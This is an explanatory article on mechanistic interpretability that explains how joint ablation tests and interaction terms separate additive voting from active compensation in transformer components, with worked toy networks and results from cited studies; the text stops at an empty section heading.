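# Joint ablation tests: telling additive voting from active compensation in neural networks

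## Why can removing one part at a time not show how a network survives the loss?

A joint ablation test checks whether disabling two parts of a trained neural network together causes a loss equal to the sum of the losses from disabling each part alone. The test belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies which parts of a network produce a given behaviour and how. The field's basic tool is ablation, in which a researcher overwrites one part's output with an uninformative value while the network runs and measures the change in behaviour. As in lesion studies in neuroscience, a large loss indicates that the part is important, and a small loss suggests that it hardly matters.

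The second inference often fails in large language models. Researchers have deleted parts that clearly support the right answer and seen that answer keep most of its lead. There are two possible explanations. Under *additive voting*, several parts each added support for the same answer, and the remaining support was enough. Under *active compensation*, other parts changed their output after the deletion and made up some of the loss. Which explanation is right affects much other work. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) note in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that researchers rely on ablation to find the parts behind a behaviour, to attribute an answer to its sources and to judge whether a model has unlearned something.

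### The residual stream and the logit margin

Most of the experiments are on transformers, the type of network used in current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP, or feed-forward layer, processes each position separately.

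*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in the terms that later work on ablation builds on. Every position has a running total, called the residual stream. Each head and each MLP reads its input from that total and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs add. Here, a *component* is any unit that a researcher can remove: a head, an MLP, a single neuron, a learned feature or a whole block.

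Heads in the same layer cannot affect each other, but earlier layers can affect later ones. A head in layer 10 receives a sum that includes layer 5's output, so deleting part of layer 5 changes the input to every later layer and may change their outputs too. This architecture makes both explanations possible, since voting relies on the addition of outputs and compensation relies on the layers running in sequence.

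After the last layer, the model rescales the final total (normalisation) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix called the unembedding. This produces one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Another function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

A much-studied example is the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which a competent model completes the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The natural measure of success is the *logit margin*: the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Since the residual stream is a sum, the margin is also a sum, with one term per component, provided the normalisation factor stays fixed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer this measure partly for that reason in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A component that adds 2 logits to the margin might raise a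 probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Taking the difference between two names also cancels the effect of components that raise the logits of names in general.

### What takes the place of a removed component

Later layers need some input, so a researcher who removes a component has to put another value in its place. There are three common choices:

- *Zero ablation* replaces the output with zeros.
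- *Mean ablation* replaces it with the component's average output over many inputs.
- *Resample ablation* replaces it with the output that the same component produced on a different input.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. An average is closer to the component's usual range. Resampling, which takes the value from a run on another input, keeps the value realistic and lets the researcher choose what to remove. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda insert values from a run on "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". This changes the landmark but keeps the language and the type of question the same.

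The choice of replacement strongly affects the measured damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can cause damage. *Deletion* is the loss of the component's information about the input. *Spoofing* is harm from the replacement itself, which may make later layers respond as if to a different input, or may combine with other signals into a state that never arose in training. To estimate the share of each, they searched for the constant that did the least damage. A constant holds no information about the input, so any extra damage from another uninformative replacement must come from spoofing.

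Li and Janson ran the comparison on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, with the IOI task. For the median head or MLP, the best constant caused about 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. They measured damage as a loss over the model's output, so the percentages may not carry over exactly to logit margins. Still, a statement such as "removing this head lowers the logit margin by 0.2" has no fixed meaning unless the reader knows what replaced the head's output.

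### Direct effect and single effect

Suppose a small network has a margin of 2.0 logits in favour of "Mary". Head A contributes 1.0 of this. Head B, in a later layer, contributes 0.2, and the rest of the network contributes 0.8.

A researcher first sets A's output to zero and holds every other component at its output from the intact run. The margin falls by 1.0, to 1.0. This drop is A's *direct effect*, the amount that A itself adds to the answer's score. In practice, researchers can calculate it without a second run by projecting A's output through the unembedding, which is usually called direct logit attribution.

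Next the researcher deletes A again and lets the later layers run on the altered residual stream. Suppose B's contribution now rises from 0.2 to 1.0, and the margin settles at 1.8. The *single effect* of A, written Δ(A), is the drop in the measured output when only A is missing and the rest of the network can respond. Here it is 0.2, where positive numbers mean damage. Researchers who study causation call the same quantity the total effect.

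Either effect can be larger than the other. A head in an early layer may add nothing directly to the margin but supply information that several later heads need, so its direct effect is zero and its single effect is large. Before 2023, researchers could reasonably have expected most discrepancies to be of this kind, since deleting a component removes its own contribution and may also disrupt other components that depend on it.

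### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the opposite in most layers of a Chinchilla-family language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. Their 1,209 prompts came from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements, and were unfinished facts, such as a baseball player's name followed by "professionally plays the sport of".

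For each prompt, the researchers recorded how much each attention and MLP layer added to the logit of the model's top answer. They then ablated the layers one at a time, using replacement outputs from 15 other prompts, and recorded all the contributions again. If ablating a layer only did damage, the logit should have fallen by at least as much as that layer had directly added. For most prompts and layers, it fell by less.

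The second set of recordings showed where the difference came from. In one example, when the researchers ablated the attention part of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 added much more to the answer than it had in the intact model. Most other attention layers hardly changed. This growth of one part after the loss of another is called the "Hydra effect", after the monster that grew new heads. Several later MLP layers, which had been lowering the answer's logit, lowered it less after the ablation. All this happened even though the model was trained without dropout, the random switching-off of parts that researchers had suspected as the cause.

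McGrath and colleagues measured the response over the whole collection by adding up the changes in all layers downstream of each ablation and comparing the total with the direct effect of the ablated layer. The fit was closest at layer 23, where the downstream response explained 92% of the variance in the changes between the intact and the ablated network. This figure measures how regularly the response went with the loss, not how much of the loss was repaired. At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. At every layer past the thirteenth, the line relating response to direct effect had a slope below one, so repair was incomplete.

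The researchers also compared the other layers before and after each deletion, so they could tell that layer 20 had changed. They could not tell how much of layer 18's role it had taken over. Layer 20 might have restored only layer 18's lost contribution to the answer's logit, or it might also have restored the intermediate information that layer 18 would have passed to other layers. McGrath and colleagues wrote that separating these two hypotheses would take more detailed studies with multiple ablations. Both hypotheses concern the extent of compensation, so the remark does not bear on whether compensation or voting had kept the answer in place.

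### Measuring self-repair

A whole layer is a large thing to remove, and a set of factual prompts is a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, went down to individual attention heads and used ordinary training text. They defined *self-repair* as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. Both changes are negative when something is lost. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For head A in the small network above, the same sum gives 0.8.

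The measure can also be negative. If a head supported the answer and removing it lowers the answer's score by more than the head's direct effect, later components do worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage.

Rushing and Nanda's main experiment used Pythia-1B, one of a family of open models that share their training data and differ in size. They ablated each head by resampling over a million tokens of text. Removing many of the heads hurt performance less than their direct effects would predict, and the pattern recurred in other model families. But the repair was usually partial, and for the same head it varied widely from token to token. Head 14 in layer 20 of Pythia-410M had sizeable direct effects, but they had no clear relation to the change in the logit. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without it. Rushing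 and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism, which Ahmad and colleagues now dispute.

The formula measures a gap but not its cause. Some of the gap appears even for heads in a final layer followed only by normalisation. Here, self-repair therefore means only that ablating a component changes the output less than its direct effect would predict. Compensation is one possible explanation.

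The gap varies between models, so the 70% from the Hydra study does not hold for all language models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) damaged ten of the attention heads that retrieve the right name in the IOI task in Pythia-410M. They did this by storing the heads' weights at very low precision, with a deliberately crude rounding scheme. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, while the output fell by 0.54. They then compared six Pythia models by ablation, at points where the heads had lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up for the whole loss and ended about 0.05 logits above its starting margin. The largest, with 12 billion, ended about 0.38 logits below its starting margin.

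In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, Gupta and colleagues removed more and more retrieval heads at once. The sum of the missing heads' direct effects eventually predicted a negative margin, meaning the model would favor the wrong name, but the average margin stayed positive. The remaining votes could not have produced that result at their original strength.

### Two explanations of one number

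The two explanations can now be put exactly. Let d(A) be A's direct effect, and let r(A) be the total change in everything else that reaches the margin after A's removal: the other components' contributions and the effect of normalisation. Then

Δ(A) = d(A) − r(A).

Gupta and colleagues use a more detailed version of this identity, with r(A) split into three parts.

In additive voting, the components contribute to the same answer independently, and none changes its output when another is removed. With normalisation fixed, r(A) is then zero and the single effect equals the direct effect. In active compensation, at least one other component changes its output after the removal, in the direction that restores the behaviour. If these changes outweigh any harmful ones, r(A) is positive and the single effect understates the direct effect. A network can do both, with some components keeping the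 same output while others compensate.

A small Δ(A) does not determine d(A) or r(A), because it can result from either a small vote that no other component replaced or a large vote that other components compensated for. The table compares the earlier small network with a second one, in which ten heads add 0.2 logits each and never respond to one another.

| | Ten equal votes | One large vote with compensation |
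|---|---|---|
| Margin in the intact network | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Contribution of A | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Contribution of B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Contribution of everything else | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Contribution of B after A is gone | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Margin without A | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Δ(A) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Margin without B | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Δ(B) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Removing B alone lowers the margin by 0.2 in both networks, because in the second network A is still present and B has nothing to compensate for. A researcher who removed A and B one at a time and recorded only the margin would get the same four numbers from both networks.

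Measuring the direct effects as well helps for components near the output. In the table, the direct effects differ, 0.2 against 1.0. The measurement helps less for earlier components. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large single effects and almost no direct effect. Suppose an early head has a direct effect of zero and a single effect of 0.2. It may feed a later head that contributes 0.2 logits, or it may feed one that contributes 1.0, with another head compensating for most of the loss. Subtracting the direct effect from the single effect gives 0.2 in both cases.

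Even a clear gap is a net figure. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer shift a little after a head is ablated, in directions that largely cancel, so there could be many such changes even when the gap is zero. A positive gap does not show which component is responsible. Ahmad and colleagues point out that one deletion also cannot show whether that component switched on after the loss or had been responding in proportion to A's signal all along.

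The problem gets worse when the measure only registers whether the answer changed. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. They ablated a small group of attention heads together, between 2.5 and 4.8% of all heads depending on the model. In 68 to 96% of the cases that the intact model had got right, the answer switched from the usual colour to the colour in the picture. Counting switched answers is a poor way to measure what each head in such a group contributes. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this kind of measure can make a sizeable contributor look unimportant, because removing it alone is not enough to switch the answer. If single removals switch few answers, many heads may each be adding a modest vote, or the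 remaining heads may be compensating. The count cannot distinguish these explanations because it does not measure what the remaining heads did.

In the extreme case, removing one part has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit in which a component C fires if either A or B does. Removing only A or only B changes nothing, because the other is enough to make C fire. Both signals were present from the start, so neither is compensating for the loss of the other. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research systematically misses such causes because its methods define a cause as something whose absence would have changed the outcome. Philosophers also recognise preemption, where one cause produces the outcome and a second would have produced it if the first had been absent. A dormant backup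 is a second cause of this kind, and removing it from the intact network also has no effect.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of this limit for any score that depends only on a component's activation in the intact network, the output's sensitivity to it, and the effect of ablating it alone. A network can exist in which a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component match on all three measurements. Any such score must then rank the two equally, even though the backup becomes essential once the main component is removed. The proof shows that such cases are possible but not how common they are. A backup that is already slightly active in the intact network may score differently from an irrelevant component.

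Single ablations can often still find the main components. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that backup tends to be lossy, so if later layers restore 70% of a contribution, the other 30% is still visible, which is a fairly large effect for an important component. Rushing and Nanda add that a researcher looking for a circuit, the small set of components behind a behaviour, only has to sort components into important and unimportant. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a moderate underestimate seldom changes the sorting. This argument is weaker for borderline components, and it does not cover dormant backups. It also does not settle whether a head with a large direct effect and perfect repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for, a question Rushing and Nanda raise themselves.

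Removing A and B in the same run does distinguish the two networks in the table. The first network's margin falls to 1.6 logits, a drop equal to the sum of the two single effects, while the second's falls to 0.8.

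## What does each explanation predict when two parts are removed together?

If two components vote independently, removing both should do exactly as much damage as the two separate removals added together. If one compensates for the other, removing both should do more damage than that sum, because the joint removal also takes away the repair. Both predictions hold, but the amount of damage doesn't reliably show which explanation is correct. Components that never respond to each other can also produce extra damage, and a network can compensate for a loss without producing any.

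### Four runs and one interaction term

A joint test of A and B needs four runs on the same prompt: one with the network intact, one without A, one without B and one without either. Statisticians call this a two-by-two factorial design. Subtracting the margin in each of the three damaged runs from the intact margin gives Δ(A), Δ(B) and the *joint effect*, Δ(AB). The *interaction* is the part of the joint effect that the single effects do not account for:

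I(A,B) = Δ(AB) − Δ(A) − Δ(B).

A positive interaction means more damage than the sum (*superadditive* damage), and a negative one means less (*subadditive* damage).

The network of ten equal votes above has an interaction of zero. The network with one large vote and compensation has an interaction of +0.8, which is also how much B's contribution grew after A's removal.

To see why the two numbers match, suppose A adds a to the margin, B takes A's output as input and adds b(a), and the rest of the network adds a fixed amount r.

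| Run | Margin |
|---|---|
| Intact | a + b(a) + r |
| Without A | b(0) + r |
| Without B | a + r |
| Without either | r |

Substituting these margins into the definition gives I(A,B) = b(0) − b(a), so under these assumptions the interaction is the change in B's contribution when A is removed.

The interaction can also be interpreted without the assumptions. Δ(AB) − Δ(A) is the effect of removing B from a network that has already lost A. Subtracting Δ(B), the effect of removing B from the intact network, gives the change in B's importance when A is absent. The same number is also the change in A's importance when B is absent, so it can't be used to tell which component responds to the other. In a transformer, the order of the layers helps determine this, because only the later component can respond to the earlier one.

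### Six small networks

In each network below, the rest of the model adds a fixed 1 logit to the margin, and removing a component means setting its output to zero.

- *Independent voters.* A always writes 2 and B always writes 1.
- *Backup.* A writes 2. B reads A's current output, a, and writes 1 + 0.5(2 − a). It therefore contributes 1 in the intact network and 2 without A.
- *Counterweight.* A writes 2, and B writes −0.5a. It contributes −1 in the intact network and nothing without A.
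- *Duplicate signals.* A and B each send a signal of strength 2 to a later component, which writes the larger of the two to the margin. A and B add nothing to the margin directly.
- *Relay.* A sends a signal of strength 1 to B, which passes it on to the margin. A adds nothing directly.
- *Silent backup.* A writes 2. B writes nothing as long as A's output is at least 1, and writes 1 if A's output falls below that threshold.

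| Network | Intact margin | Δ(A) | Δ(B) | Δ(AB) | I(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent voters | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Backup | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1 |
| Counterweight | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| Duplicate signals | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Relay | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Silent backup | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |

In the backup network, removing A takes away 2 logits, but B restores 1. Removing B as well prevents this compensation, so the joint effect is 3 logits instead of the predicted 2.

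The counterweight is less intuitive, because removing B alone improves the margin. Once A is gone, B has nothing to counteract, so removing it no longer helps. The single effects add up to no net damage, but removing both parts lowers the margin by 1 logit. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, measured this pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Removing two heads that push against names already copied by other heads raised the margin by 2.270 logits. Removing three of the heads that copy the right name lowered it by 0.304. These effects add up to a rise of 1.966, but removing all five heads raised the margin by only 0.136, an interaction of +1.830.

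The backup, the counterweight and the silent backup have the same Δ(A) and the same interaction, because removing A raises B's contribution by 1 logit in all three. They differ only in B's contribution while A is intact, which Δ(B) measures. Testing only with A fully present or fully absent cannot show whether B responds gradually or at a threshold. A linear backup and a counterweight can follow the same rule except for a constant.

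The network with duplicate signals has the largest interaction, although neither A nor B ever changes its output. This is the overdetermination described earlier, or passive duplication. Other readers whose output levels off as their input grows can also produce a positive interaction. A positive interaction therefore fits both active compensation and passive duplication. To tell them apart, a researcher has to examine how B responds when A is removed, for instance by freezing B at its output from the intact network.

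In the relay, the interaction has the opposite sign because the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the single effects. Cutting the chain at either end stops the signal, so a second cut has no further effect, and adding the single effects counts the same change in the logit twice.

### What a zero interaction can hide

Independent voting predicts zero interaction, but other arrangements can also produce it. The simplest involves a third component. Suppose A writes 2 logits, B writes 1, and C writes 1 + 0.5(2 − a), where a is A's current output, so C is a backup for A. Removing either A or B lowers the total output by 1 logit, and removing both lowers it by 2. The interaction between A and B is zero because B plays no part in the compensation, even though C is compensating for A. Only a joint test of A and C would reveal this.

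A third component can also turn the interaction negative. Suppose A and B each add 1 to the logit, and C adds 1 only if both are missing. Removing either A or B alone lowers the logit by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1, as in the relay. Here the small joint effect does come from compensation, but by C, which the test left in place.

If B relays part of A's signal and also strengthens its own vote as that signal weakens, the two effects may cancel, leaving B's contribution unchanged.

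Cancellation can also happen across prompts. Suppose the same two components behave like the backup network on half the prompts and like the relay on the other half. The averages are then as follows.

| Prompts | Δ(A) | Δ(B) | Δ(AB) | I(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half with a backup | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1 |
| Half with a relay | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The bottom row exactly matches what two independent voters worth 1 logit each would give, although the components do not vote independently on any single prompt. Erramilli warns that any effect averaged over diverse prompts can blend different mechanisms and describe none of them accurately. This is a realistic danger, since Rushing and Nanda found that repair for the same head varied widely from token to token.

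Plotting a histogram of the interaction for each prompt would reveal the two groups in this example, because every prompt has an interaction of +1 or −1. Averaging these values does not help, because the definition only adds and subtracts margins, so the result is the same as calculating the interaction from the average margins.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes some of the same patterns in terms of logic circuits. It classifies how several components can feed one receiving component. In an AND gate, the receiver works only if all its inputs are present. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately to a sum.

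They built all three in a toy transformer with two heads, A and B, that feed one unit. For the AND and OR gates, each head sends a signal of 1. If x is the total input, the AND unit computes ReLU(x − 1) and the OR unit computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For the ADDER gate, B's signal is 1.5 and the unit computes ReLU(x). These settings give the following effects.

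| Gate | Intact output | Δ(A) | Δ(B) | Δ(AB) | I(A,B) | Gain from restoring A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |

The independent voters above form an ADDER gate, and the duplicate signals form an OR gate. The linear backup and the counterweight fit none of the three gate types, because B's output depends on A.

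The last column concerns how researchers look for important components. They can run the model on a clean prompt and replace one component's output with its output from a corrupted prompt, such as one with a different name. This is called resampling, or *noising*. Or they can run the model on the corrupted prompt and restore one component's clean output, which is called *denoising*. Heimersheim and Nanda pointed out in their guide to patching that the two procedures find different things, and Chen and colleagues explained why, gate by gate.

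Corrupting one input of an OR gate in a clean run changes nothing, because the other input still carries the clean signal. A search that corrupts one input at a time therefore misses the gate. In a corrupted run, neither input carries the signal, so restoring either one switches the receiver back on. For an AND gate, corrupting either input in a clean run switches the receiver off, but restoring one input in a corrupted run has no effect while the other is still corrupted. Both procedures find the inputs of an ADDER gate.

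The interaction I(A,B) measures this asymmetry. When both inputs to a gate are corrupted, restoring A alone gains Δ(AB) − Δ(B). Corrupting A alone loses Δ(A). The gain minus the loss is I(A,B), which is 1 − 0 = 1 for the OR gate, 0 − 1 = −1 for the AND gate and 1 − 1 = 0 for the ADDER gate.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this relationship in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. For any single component, the noising and denoising effects differ by the interaction between that component and all the routes that bypass it. They define this interaction as the noising effect minus the denoising effect, so a backup has a negative value in their paper and a positive one in the convention used here.

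The gap can be large. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both procedures. On a test of subject-verb agreement, where the clean and corrupted prompts differ in one word, the rank correlation was 0.996. On the IOI task in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15, so a researcher's list of important heads would depend heavily on the direction of the experiment. They explain the difference partly by noting that the interaction tends to be small when the two prompts produce similar activations, even if the same components are involved.

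A greedy search recovers only one of the two inputs to an OR gate. It tests one connection at a time and removes any that seems unimportant before testing the next. It removes the first input it tests, which makes the second essential, so it keeps the second. The order of the search therefore determines which input remains. Gradient-based estimates that leave all the other connections in place find neither input.

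Chen and colleagues used the asymmetry to sort the connections in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. They then removed one or two connections to the same receiver and measured the change in the model's output distribution. Removing two AND connections changed the output about as much as removing one. Removing one OR connection changed it little. Removing two ADDER connections changed it much more than removing one.

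The single removals only weakly confirm the OR group, since Chen and colleagues had selected those connections partly because noising them did little. The sorting also depends on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising search keeps many more than the denoising search, some true ADDER connections end up in the AND group. To address this, Chen and colleagues had both searches keep the same number of connections, which assumes that equal numbers are the right match.

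The groups made sense given what the heads do. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, and AND gates joined heads with different functions. For example, induction heads, which look up what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, needed input from both heads that detect repeated tokens and heads that carry information about the preceding token.

Heimersheim and Nanda link AND gates with serial dependence, where a later head needs an earlier one. Removing components has the same pattern of effects in an AND gate as in a relay where head A feeds head B, but restoring them gives different results. Restoring B's clean output is enough to recover the answer in the relay, because that output already contains A's information, while restoring only one input of an AND gate is not enough. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also argue that interactions reflect a wider range of relationships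 than AND and OR. For example, a head may harm the answer only while another head is active.

Whether a network contains an AND gate can also depend on which units a researcher removes. Erramilli used Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into working transformers, to build models that detect the letter A followed by the letter B. The compiled model has one internal coordinate that records whether the pattern is present. An additive description was exact when the units included that coordinate. For the same program, when the units were only the separate coordinates for "previous letter is A" and "current letter is B", the additive description explained about half of the variation in the detector, and adding the product of the two made it exact again. An interaction between two heads therefore describes the heads as whole units, and the neurons or features inside them may interact differently.

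### Two uses of "redundancy"

Researchers use "redundancy" both when removing two parts together does more damage than the sum of removing each alone and when it does less. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, calls superadditive damage "the signature of redundancy". Wang grouped attention heads by how strongly their weights connect them and ablated a group that supports copying from earlier in the text. In GPT-2 medium, removing the group's five main copying heads destroyed 4.7% of the ability, and removing the other 42 heads destroyed 75.4%. Removing all 47 destroyed 93.4%, which is 13.3 percentage points more than the sum of the two separate losses.

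The same division in GPT-2 small gives the opposite sign, with losses of 60.8% and 72.9% separately and 94.7% together. This may be because some of the heads form a chain. The measure also leaves little room for a larger joint effect, since the separate losses add up to more than 100%.

Two other papers use "redundancy" for subadditive damage. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examines sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. It divides the joint damage from removing two heads by the sum of the separate damages, and calls the pair redundant if the ratio is below one. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the same label to heads in a small transformer that classifies sprays of particles from high-energy collisions.

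"Redundant" can describe either the components or the removal. In the network with duplicate signals, the components are redundant because either can do the job without the other. In the relay, the second removal is redundant because the first already causes all the damage. The words "superadditive" and "subadditive" avoid this ambiguity.

*Gotta Catch them all* describes three heads in its subadditive pairs as "mutually substitutable backup heads", but substitution predicts the superadditive pattern, in which removing one head does little damage and removing both does a lot. In one of the pairs, heads 10 and 11 in layer 22, removing both changed the output by 0.004, while the separate changes add up to 0.019. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so neither could have responded to the loss of the other. The study also measured damage as KL divergence, a distance between probability distributions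 that need not add up even for independent votes.

The particle classifier results also have a problem with pairs of heads from the same layer. In all four such pairs, the joint effect is within 0.001 of the effect of removing just one of the two heads. For example, the classifier's most strongly subadditive pair, two heads in the first layer, has a joint effect of 0.732 and a summed effect of 2.244. The sums reported for different pairs imply that these heads have individual effects of about 1.51 and 0.73, so removing both had the same effect as removing only the weaker one. The same pattern would appear if the second ablation had overwritten the first, so these four pairs are poor evidence of redundancy in either sense.

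The pairs from different layers do not have this problem. The most important head in the first layer had interactions of −0.31 to −0.44 with the four later heads in the circuit. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* attributes these to compensation by the rest of the circuit. But its tracing experiments found that this head sends information to all four, and a partial relay would also make the interactions negative.

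### More than two components

With three components, pairs no longer tell the whole story. The single effects and the three pairwise interactions may still leave part of the joint effect unexplained, and the remainder is the three-way interaction:

I(A,B,C) = Δ(ABC) − Δ(AB) − Δ(AC) − Δ(BC) + Δ(A) + Δ(B) + Δ(C).

The alternating signs come from the inclusion-exclusion principle. Each pair's joint effect already includes two single effects, so subtracting all three pairs removes every single effect twice, and the formula adds each back once. Rearranging the terms gives

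Δ(ABC) = Δ(A) + Δ(B) + Δ(C) + I(A,B) + I(A,C) + I(B,C) + I(A,B,C).

The same method works for any number of components, with one term for each subset. Mathematicians call it a Möbius transform. Gong et al. and Vaidvanathan et al. both use it to break down the effect of removing a set of components.

Two networks illustrate what we can learn from the extra term. In one, three components send the same signal of 2, and any one of them is enough. In the other, a receiver writes 2 only if all three signals are present.

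| | Any one is enough | All three are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each single effect | 0 | 2 |
| Joint effect of each pair | 0 | 2 |
| Joint effect of all three | 2 | 2 |
| Each pairwise interaction | 0 | −2 |
| Three-way interaction | +2 | +2 |

If any one of the three components is enough on its own, removing one or two of them has no effect, and damage appears only when all three are removed. A researcher who tested only single components and pairs would wrongly conclude that the three were irrelevant and did not interact.

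The table also shows that the sign of a three-way interaction has no simple meaning. The interaction is +2 in both networks, although one is a three-way OR gate and the other a three-way AND gate. For the AND gate, the single effects add up to 6 and the pairwise terms subtract 6, so the three-way term must be +2 to give the true total of 2. The rule that links positive interactions to duplication or compensation applies only to pairs, and even there a positive interaction could mean either.

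Real models produce higher-order terms. Erramilli tested three groups of heads on the IOI task: heads that copy the right name, their backups, and heads that suppress copied names. After accounting for the groups' individual effects and pairwise interactions, the remaining three-way term was 0.319 logits when averages replaced the missing outputs and 0.601 logits when zeros replaced them.

Interactions can also change as more heads are removed. In *Gotta Catch them all*, removing the six top-ranked heads for one type of sycophancy did only 18% as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. For the top ten, the figure was 96%. Near-additive damage from ten heads therefore does not show that smaller groups among them act independently. Removed heads cannot compensate for anything, so the six-head result does not support the paper's conclusion that those heads "compensate for each other"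 when all are gone.

Measuring every term becomes impractical as the number of components grows. Three components require 8 runs per prompt, ten require 1,024, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have 10,296 pairs before counting larger groups. Researchers often treat a group of heads as a single component, so testing two groups takes only four runs per prompt. The interaction between the two groups then combines the terms of every order that include at least one head from each.

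Gong and colleagues use a related shortcut to look for backups. They measure the effect of removing a candidate component twice, once with a known set of main components, S, intact and once with S removed. They prove that the change in the candidate's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with members of S, at every order. In the example where any one signal is enough, let S be A and B. Removing C has no effect in the intact network but lowers the output by 2 logits when A and B are gone, so the comparison detects the three-way interaction that every pairwise test missed. The method takes two shared runs plus two more for each candidate, but it cannot show which subsets of S are responsible for the change.

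Their ranking then compares the sizes of the two effects, regardless of whether they help or harm the answer. This separates backups from counterweights, which the interaction alone does not. In the six-network table, both pairs have an interaction of +1. For the backup, the size of the effect of removing B rises from 1 to 2 after A is removed, so the pair scores positively. For the counterweight, it falls from 1 to 0, so the pair scores negatively.

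## Can the choice of output measure create an interaction that is not in the network?

Yes, two components that vote independently have zero interaction in logits, but the same ablations can show a large interaction in probability, accuracy or loss. These measures are nonlinear functions of the logit margin, so equal changes in the margin can produce unequal changes in the measure. Even the margin is not perfectly additive, because the model rescales the sum of its components' outputs before computing the logits.

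### Two votes on three scales

Suppose a model chooses only between "Mary" and "John". The probability of "Mary" is then the logistic function of the margin m:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

This function is S-shaped. It is steepest at m = 0, where both names have a probability of 0.5, and flattens as the probability approaches 0 or 1. Many studies instead measure damage as a rise in loss, the negative natural logarithm of the right answer's probability.

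The table shows two pairs of pure votes.

| | Margin 3, two votes of 1 | Margin 1, two votes of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, intact | 0.953 | 0.731 |
| Probability without one voter | 0.881 | 0.269 |
| Probability without both | 0.731 | 0.047 |
| Each single drop | 0.072 | 0.462 |
| Sum of the single drops | 0.144 | 0.924 |
| Joint drop | 0.222 | 0.684 |
| Interaction in logits | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction in probability | +0.08 | −0.24 |
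| Interaction in loss | +0.11 | +0.74 |

With a margin of 3, the first removal causes only a small drop because the curve is nearly flat there. The second removal starts lower down, where the curve is steeper, and causes a drop about twice as large. The joint drop is 1.54 times the sum of the single drops, which looks like the result a backup would produce.

With a margin of 1, a single removal crosses the steep middle of the curve and puts "John" ahead, so the second removal has little probability left to take away. The single drops add up to 0.924, but the joint drop cannot exceed 0.731, the probability the intact model gave "Mary".

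For any two positive votes, the interaction in probability is positive when the intact margin is larger than the average of the two votes, negative when the margin is smaller than that average, and zero when it is equal to it. The same two heads can therefore look superadditive on easy prompts and subadditive on hard ones.

Loss behaves differently because it has no upper limit. Its curve gets steeper as the margin falls, so with two possible answers, removing two votes for the right one always causes superadditive damage. In the right-hand column, the same removals are subadditive in probability and superadditive in loss.

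### Saturation and accuracy thresholds

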